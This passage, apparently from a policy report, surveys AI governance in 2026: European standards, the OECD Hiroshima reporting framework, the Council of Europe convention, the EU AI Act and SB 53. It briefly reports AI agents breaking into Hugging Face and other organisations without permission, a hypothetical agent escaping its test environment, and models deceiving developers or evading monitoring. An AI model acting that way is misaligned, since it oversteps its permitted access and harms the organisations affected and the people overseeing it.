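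By late 2026, just one of the committee's standards for the Act had been approved, and other important ones had only recently reached the enquiry stage.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for companies that provide AI systems | Approved in June 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, meaning records of what a system does | Draft sent for enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

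CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as the first European standard to support the Act. The organisations apparently did not use their option to skip the formal vote, since an iTeh Standards catalogue entry records one that closed on 11 June. The standards programme is running late. CEN and CENELEC's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, was due to reach the enquiry stage in February 2025 but reached it more than 15 months later.

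The legal status of EN 18286 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* calls it a harmonised standard that came into force on 14 October 2026. The catalogue lists it as not harmonised, but that entry predates publication. A company should check that the standard is cited in the Official Journal before relying on the presumption of conformity.

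These standards also mainly cover "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff, and do not set a limit on dangerous capabilities in frontier AI.

### What the International Telecommunication Union does on testing

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for digital technologies. Governments are its members, and companies and universities can join its technical groups for a fee. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

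The ITU's most developed work on testing AI has been in health. From 2018 to 2023 it ran a group with the World Health Organization on how to compare medical AI systems fairly. The group's basic method was to run each system on test data that its developer had never seen. Otherwise a developer could train a system on the answers, and its test score could hide poor performance in a hospital. The same principle applies to tests of frontier AI. However, the ITU has no laboratory comparable to the British institute, and it has done much more work on particular uses of AI than on loss of control or weapons.

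The ITU's advantage is that nearly every country is a member, including many that have no testing institute and send nobody to SC 42. It is therefore a reasonable place to spread test methods that other bodies have developed.

### Speed and the cost of attending

ISO standards typically take about three years to go from proposal to publication. If the trend in the Scientific Panel's preliminary report continued, the length of task that AI agents can complete would grow at least thirtyfold in that time. A standard that specified a particular test could therefore be out of date when it was published.

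Defenders of the slow drafting process reply that ISO/IEC 42001 covers management because a duty to assess risks before release still applies when a better model comes out. The argument is sound, but someone still has to supply current tests, and the institutes' network had only just finished its first guide in July 2026. Slow drafting also gives national bodies time to find errors. CEN and CENELEC gave up some of that time when they allowed standards to skip the formal vote.

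Who drafts the standards depends largely on funding, because ISO and the European standards organisations do not pay experts for their time. An employer or a government has to cover months of work and often travel, which a large technology company can afford more easily than a charity or a ministry in a poor country. A complainant in a European Ombudsman case had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21 while preparing a report on the subject.

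Defenders answer that each country has one vote in ISO, whatever its size, and that public interest groups take part. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for stronger protection and accountability. However, ANEC receives EU funding, and consumers in most other parts of the world have no equivalent. Voting on a finished draft also gives a country less influence than helping to write it.

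### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 relied on disclosure. During Japan's presidency in 2023, its members agreed on a code of conduct, known as the Hiroshima code, that recommends 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. They later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies applied it. The OECD launched the result, the Hiroshima reporting framework, at the Paris summit in February 2025.

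The framework is a questionnaire. Companies describe their practices under seven themes, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists:

- how they identify and evaluate risks
- how they manage those risks and keep information secure
- what they publish about their systems
- who is responsible inside the organisation, and how it handles incidents
- how people can recognise AI-generated content
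- what they invest in safety research
- how their work serves wider human and global interests

The OECD publishes participants' answers so that anyone can compare them, but it does not certify that they are true. When it announced the framework, it stressed that listing a participant was not an endorsement, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

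Nineteen companies submitted reports in time for the first publication in April 2025, and 25 did so over the year. The early participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the reports. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The companies had supplied the evidence themselves, so a more cautious conclusion would have been that they reported taking such steps.

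### The May 2026 update

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It had tested the new questionnaire with organisations from seven countries, and the OECD (2026) describes four main changes:

- a simpler format, meant especially for small and medium-sized companies
- different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or merely use AI
- new questions on AI agents
- links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI

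Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. Readers can use the tick boxes to count how many organisations follow a practice, which was difficult when each company answered in its own words. But a tick box is easier to fill in without much thought, so the written answers remain important.

At the launch, 55 organisations were listed as having promised to report. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as a public transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, although both had taken part in the first round and could still report without a pledge. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were also missing.

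The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, so at least 24 of the 55 organisations that promised to report had not done so by then. The OECD has extended the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027. More organisations reported than in 2025, but the wider membership is weak evidence of how frontier AI developers behave. For understanding severe risks, detailed reports from a few leading developers would be more useful than many reports from companies that use their models.

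The new questions about agents showed that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use them. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of these described a specific way of identifying the risks. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. That is low, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a company's bank account. One of the eight was a business of fewer than ten people, so the method does not require a large safety department.

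Critics of self-reporting argue that a company can describe its rules accurately but leave out the occasions when it ignored them. The OECD does not inspect the company's records. Supporters reply that companies also benefit from writing the report. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cites feedback from companies that found reporting useful for building internal skills and coordinating departments, though this evidence also comes from the companies themselves. A stronger argument is that a published statement gives customers, journalists and regulators something specific to check later.

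### The G7 summit at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, less than a month after the OECD launched the new version. They adopted a call for a safer digital space for minors, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima framework.

The OECD still runs the framework and accepts reports, but the omission removes one reason to take part. The scheme is voluntary and has no fines, so companies join largely for their reputation, and praise from seven heads of government would have been valuable. The silence probably reflects the leaders' priorities more than any objection, since the French presidency had supported the launch, which took place on the margins of a meeting of digital ministers in Paris. Still, the G7 governments asked for the framework, and if their leaders do not mention it, companies may reasonably conclude that few people in power will notice whether they report.

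### The OECD's classification of AI incidents

The Hiroshima questionnaire covers how a company handles incidents, but it is not a register of them. The OECD is working on that separately, and began by agreeing on terms. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, it would be an incident if an AI agent emptied a customer's bank account, but a hazard if the bank's software blocked the transfer in time.

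In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, including the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing. Governments that use the format in their own reporting schemes can compare or combine their records. Without shared categories, one government might count a thousand wrong answers from a chatbot as a thousand incidents, while another might count none.

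The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database of cases collected from news reports. It doesn't need companies' cooperation, but it misses cases that journalists don't hear about. A celebrity deepfake is likely to be in the news within hours, while an AI agent's failed attempt to leave a company's test environment may never be reported unless the company discloses it. Such near misses are among the most useful cases for preventing more serious incidents.

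Supporters of the OECD's work don't claim it can fill this gap, but they argue that governments need a shared vocabulary before they can write compatible reporting laws. Diplomats who want the next Global Dialogue to agree on a definition of an AI incident could start from the OECD's. They may meet some resistance, because the OECD has only 38 members, most of them rich, and the majority of UN members had no part in writing the definition.

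## Rules that already bind: the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

Two legal instruments set rules for AI across national borders. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries and covers foreign companies that sell AI there. By late 2026 the European Commission had begun to enforce parts of the AI Act, but the convention still had too few ratifications to bind anyone.

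### Who can join the convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Britain, Türkiye and Ukraine. It is separate from the EU, although every EU country belongs to it. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 other states, and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. All of these governments may sign. Other countries, such as India and South Africa, can join only after the convention is in force and only by invitation, which requires the consent of every party.

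Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 20 states and the EU had signed by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May.

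| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members, high-income | Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Council of Europe members, middle-income | Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Ukraine |
| Countries outside the Council of Europe | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisation | European Union |

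The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify. The EU joined for its whole territory, so no EU country has signed separately, and the three member states will probably have to come from the 15 in the table. Even if four signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

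All five signatories from outside the Council of Europe are high-income countries. Argentina, Mexico and Peru, which are middle-income, took part in the drafting but have not signed. The United States signed under the Biden administration and looks unlikely to ratify under a government that opposes global governance of AI.

### What the convention would require

The Council of Europe convention lists seven principles for AI activities: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. Governments that join must also give people ways to contest decisions made with AI. If an authority uses AI to refuse someone a disability benefit, for example, that person must get enough information to challenge the decision and be able to complain to a competent body. People must also be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI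 system.

The convention requires governments to assess repeatedly how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to act on what they find. They must also be able to ban or suspend particular uses. Each country chooses its own methods. The convention has no test for dangerous capabilities and no fines, so its effect on frontier AI would depend almost entirely on national law.

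The convention covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's provisions directly or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway chose to apply the provisions directly, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations through the AI Act, so ratification adds little to what companies in Europe already have to do.

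This flexibility made the convention easier for governments with very different legal systems to sign, but a government could also use it to apply weak measures to the private companies that develop most frontier models.

Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development, unless tests of an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

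Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will review how governments carry it out. It can hold public hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot punish a government that ignores them.

### Duties on general-purpose AI models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

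A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the legal term for models that can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the EU market has had to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to businesses that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

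Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations). A model's training total is commonly estimated as six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) times the number of tokens in the training data. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally risky.

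Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because better training methods can make a model below the threshold more capable than an older one above it. But developers can calculate the computing power used before training ends, and unlike a test result, the figure does not depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties:

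- **Evaluation:** they must test the model by current methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation:** they must assess systemic risks and reduce them.
- **Incident reporting:** they must record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
- **Security:** they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

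Unlike the risk thresholds ministers planned in Seoul, the EU's threshold only determines which models need these precautions. It does not ban the release of any model.

### A developer in Singapore

Suppose a company in Singapore, with no office in Europe, trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above the threshold. The company plans to sell access to German businesses over the internet.

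1. **Notification.** The company must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. **Representation.** Before it sells the model in the EU, it must appoint a representative there who keeps its documents and answers the authorities' questions.
3. **Preparation.** It must complete the documentation, test the model, reduce the risks and secure its systems.
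4. **Supervision after release.** If the model causes a serious incident, the company must report it. The authorities can also ask for information or access at any time.

The maximum fine for a breach is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company's turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. If its turnover were €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million. The company could avoid all these duties by keeping its model off the EU market.

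### The Code of Practice

The legal duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code that describes how to meet them. The code was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety and security chapter.

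Under that chapter, companies must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and explain why. The chapter also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". For example, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

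The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). Its current list has 21 companies that accept the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. Companies that have not accepted the whole Code must still obey the AI Act, but have to show in some other way that they do.

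*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories to the code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The promise of smaller fines does put some pressure on companies, but the accusation is exaggerated, since Meta declined to sign and can still sell its models in the EU.

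The Code also gives companies less protection than a European technical standard can, because codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms this.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. For the first year of the duties it could only advise companies and ask for their cooperation. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists them by article:

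| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a risk |
| 101 | Impose fines |

Under Article 93 the Commission can also keep a model off the market, while Britain's testing institute has no comparable power. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

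The AI Office has legal authority to examine any frontier model on the EU market, but few people to do it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Digital Omnibus entitles the office to "adequate resources" but does not specify a budget. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

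### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their four additional duties.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important cases so far. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without permission. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

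Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the blog post appeared.

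The Act may not cover either incident. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the companies' tests. The Commission can reasonably reply that if a company already sells a closely related model, weak security or poor risk assessment could affect that model too. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that exists only inside a laboratory. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

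According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still gathering information as of 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers want the Commission to go further by carrying out evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines and ordering removal from the market. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they point out that the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results. Such checks would also address the main weakness of the OECD's company reports, but they would need many more specialists than the evaluation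 unit had in July.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act shortly before most of the Act's remaining rules were due to apply. EU legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed four sets of duties.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
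| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. National preparation was indeed slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their official contact points. The legislators also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

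The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, including the four for systemic risk, and the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold did not change. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on the original date. The eight existing bans remained, and from 2 August 2026 companies still had to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot or seeing a deepfake.

The Omnibus made one change to the articles on general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act, a type of binding decision, to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. This removed one way a voluntary code could have become binding on companies that had not signed it.

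Legislators also tightened some rules. A ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. A developer whose system has other legitimate purposes can avoid the ban by adding adequate safeguards. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect offices in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

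The Omnibus therefore delayed only part of the AI Act. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against biased hiring software, but frontier AI developers such as OpenAI and Google gained no extra time for their new models.

### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several, or foreign governments may copy EU laws.

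The Council of Europe convention has no equivalent of the EU's duties on powerful models, and its signatories can choose their own measures for private companies. When the EU signed it, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen claimed that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews, but the convention is poor evidence for that.

There is a better case that EU rules affect companies. A developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so a safety test that it runs for the EU also benefits users in Brazil or Japan. Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code. But leading companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks a year before the Code existed, so the EU is not the only reason for their safety practices. Companies can also treat Europe separately, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from the EU some models that handle both images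 and text, citing unpredictable regulation.

Governments have responded in very different ways:

| Place | What it did | Relation to the EU model |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Passed a law in 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some practices | Copied much of the structure |
| South Korea | Put a law into force in January 2026 with duties for "high-impact" AI and local representatives for large foreign companies | Adapted it, with very low fines |
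| Japan | Passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and has no fines for developers | Chose a different approach |
| California | Passed a law in 2025 that makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Similar duties, mostly from American debates |
| US federal government | Attacked EU digital rules and opposed global regulation | Rejected it |

Brazil's AI bill also borrows the EU's risk categories, which have spread more widely than the EU's rules on frontier models or its large fines. South Korea and California both apply their strictest safety duties above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That number appeared in an American executive order in October 2023, before the EU had settled on its threshold, so the United States had at least as much influence on this point as the EU.

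The delay to the high-risk rules may further weaken the EU's example. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the EU's closest equivalent is due to apply, although the South Korean government promised companies at least a year without fines. Countries now drafting laws can see that the EU found its own timetable unworkable, but they can't yet tell whether the high-risk rules reduce harm.

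EU officials are seeking a global AI agreement rather than relying on other countries to copy EU rules. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed this push after Donald Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders.

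## How a voluntary declaration becomes a binding rule

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework. Few other summit promises have become law. A promise becomes binding only if a legislature, a regulator, a large buyer or a group of states makes it a requirement.

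### What makes a text binding

A text binds states under international law if they meant it to. Lawyers infer that intent from the wording and from how the states consented. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a report for the Organization of American States, describes two tests in use. The intent test relies on what the participants themselves intended, so a negotiator's statement outside the text can count heavily. The objective test relies on the subject, text and context, whatever one side later says it intended.

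The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can conflict. Suppose two governments sign an "Agreement" under which they "shall" exchange records of AI incidents, while both ministers tell reporters that it is only a political gesture. The objective test points to a treaty and the intent test to a political commitment. Hollis advises governments to avoid such disputes by stating in the text which kind of agreement they are making.

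Treaties typically have titles such as "Convention", call their members "parties" and use verbs such as "shall" and "must". Political texts are more often called "declarations", refer to "participants" and use verbs such as "intend" and "should". No single word determines whether a text is binding, and "shall work towards" is much weaker than "shall".

The consent procedure is often better evidence than the wording of whether a text is binding. A treaty normally has clauses on how a state agrees to be bound, when the treaty enters into force and how a state can leave. The New Delhi text has no such clauses. The draft circulated by the Council of the EU also calls the endorsers "participants", so the wording and the procedure both point to a political commitment.

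Unlike an agreement, the EU AI Act does not require the consent of those it binds. EU legislators passed it, and a company that sells a model in Europe must obey it.

| Text | Legal force | Precision | Monitoring of AI developers | Penalty for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | None | Low: six broad priorities | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration | None | Low: named projects without duties | None | None |
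| Hiroshima reporting framework | None | Medium: set questions under seven themes | Companies report; the OECD does not verify | None |
| WAICO's founding treaty | Binds member states | Sets up an organisation | None directly, because the members are states | None directly |
| Council of Europe convention | Will bind the states that ratify, once in force | Medium: duties for governments, which choose their own methods | National authorities | Whatever national law provides |
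| EU AI Act | Binds companies on the EU market | High: a computing threshold and listed duties | The AI Office can demand documents and access | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A binding text can still require little of developers. The Council of Europe convention, for example, covers companies' risk management in less detail than the voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire does.

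### Four routes from soft law to hard law

Other governments expect a state to honour its political commitments, but Hollis notes that these commitments have no direct legal effect. They can gain legal effect if somebody later writes them into a treaty or statute, or uses them to interpret a binding agreement. In AI policy, there are four main routes to legal effect.

Legislation is the most direct route. A legislature copies a voluntary practice into a statute, decides which companies it covers and adds a penalty. California did this in 2025, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Legislation can be quick, but it applies only within the legislature's jurisdiction.

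A law can also refer to a technical standard, as the EU AI Act does through its presumption of conformity. California's link to standards is weaker because developers only have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. For incident reports, however, the state may designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for its own rules. A developer that chooses to follow that guidance breaks California law if it fails to meet it, even if the federal agency wrote the guidance as voluntary.

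Buyers and regulators can make keeping a promise a condition of doing business. If a health ministry's contract for an AI system requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the ministry can enforce that requirement under ordinary contract law. Mia Mottley's demand for a "kill switch" as a condition of sale in Barbados would work this way, and President Macron wants to apply the same idea to whole markets. A small country has less bargaining power than the EU because a supplier can do without sales there.

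The last route is a treaty. Negotiators can reuse language from an earlier declaration, but each state has to consent again, this time to being legally bound. No declaration from the summit series has yet become a treaty.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the 16 original companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

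Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. The text also contains eight numbered commitments. The most important concern thresholds, the levels at which a company would consider a risk intolerable unless it could reduce it. Companies agreed to:

- assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, during training
- set thresholds, explain how they chose them and give specific examples of intolerable risk
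- state in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold
- hold back a model altogether if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds
- say publicly how they were carrying all this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information

They also promised to explain any later change of approach in public updates.

The companies "undertake" to do these things, a verb Hollis associates with treaties. But in the same sentence they call the commitments voluntary, and the text sets no penalty and names nobody to check compliance.

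### From Seoul to the EU Code and California

The EU included the framework duty in its July 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to meet their duties under the AI Act.

California followed with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework requirement applies to a developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

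| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to have a framework | Companies that joined | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Who sees it | The public | The AI Office | The public, with redactions allowed |
| When a model's risks are too high | Do not develop or deploy it | Do not proceed | Follow the company's own framework |
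| Revising the framework | Explain changes publicly | Review it at least yearly; send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog | Review it at least yearly; publish material changes with a justification within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | None | None in the Code; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act | $1 million per violation |

### What became stricter and what was lost

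California's biggest advance is requiring developers to follow their safety frameworks as well as publish them. A developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report dangers.

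California's SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from such use and regularly send the state confidential summaries of their assessments. The EU AI Act may not cover these models.

The main thing lost in turning the voluntary commitments into law is the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its safeguards do not work. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should not deploy the model, but nobody can punish it if it does. Under SB 53, the company must publish a summary of the test results by the time it deploys. If it deploys even though its own framework rules that out, it faces a fine of up to $1 million. If its framework says only that executives "may consider" a delay, deploying probably breaks no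 duty. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies also said they would set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, but SB 53 leaves the thresholds to the developer. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A start-up with revenue below $500 million does not have to publish a framework, however capable its model is.

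Some of the weakening came late in the bill's passage. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a €10 billion turnover is €300 million, or 3%.

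Another amendment to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Within a year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the narrowed law did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The law therefore excludes most near misses, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, considers a mistake.

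ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Supporters see the law as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, argues that the law produces evidence legislators can use to write later rules. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of them have since taken jobs at Anthropic or at the office that receives the incident reports, so they are not entirely disinterested, but they agree with ARI that verification is lacking.

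### How far the summit caused the law

The practice of publishing frameworks began before the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023, eight months before the summit. The commitments also did not cause the AI Act, because EU negotiators had already settled its duties on powerful models. EU governments gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies' commitments came out.

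California also had its own reasons to pass SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then convened an expert group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits that group for the new provisions in SB 53. Legislators also cited the group in the law's findings but did not mention Seoul there.

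The Seoul summit spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. Only a few companies had frameworks before the summit, and 12 had published one by 2025. The deadline seems to have mattered, since xAI's first draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. California's legislators then described publication as an established industry practice that some developers followed inadequately. The Seoul commitments probably made SB 53 easier to pass, because the law required what most large companies already said they did, but California might well have legislated without them.

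### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

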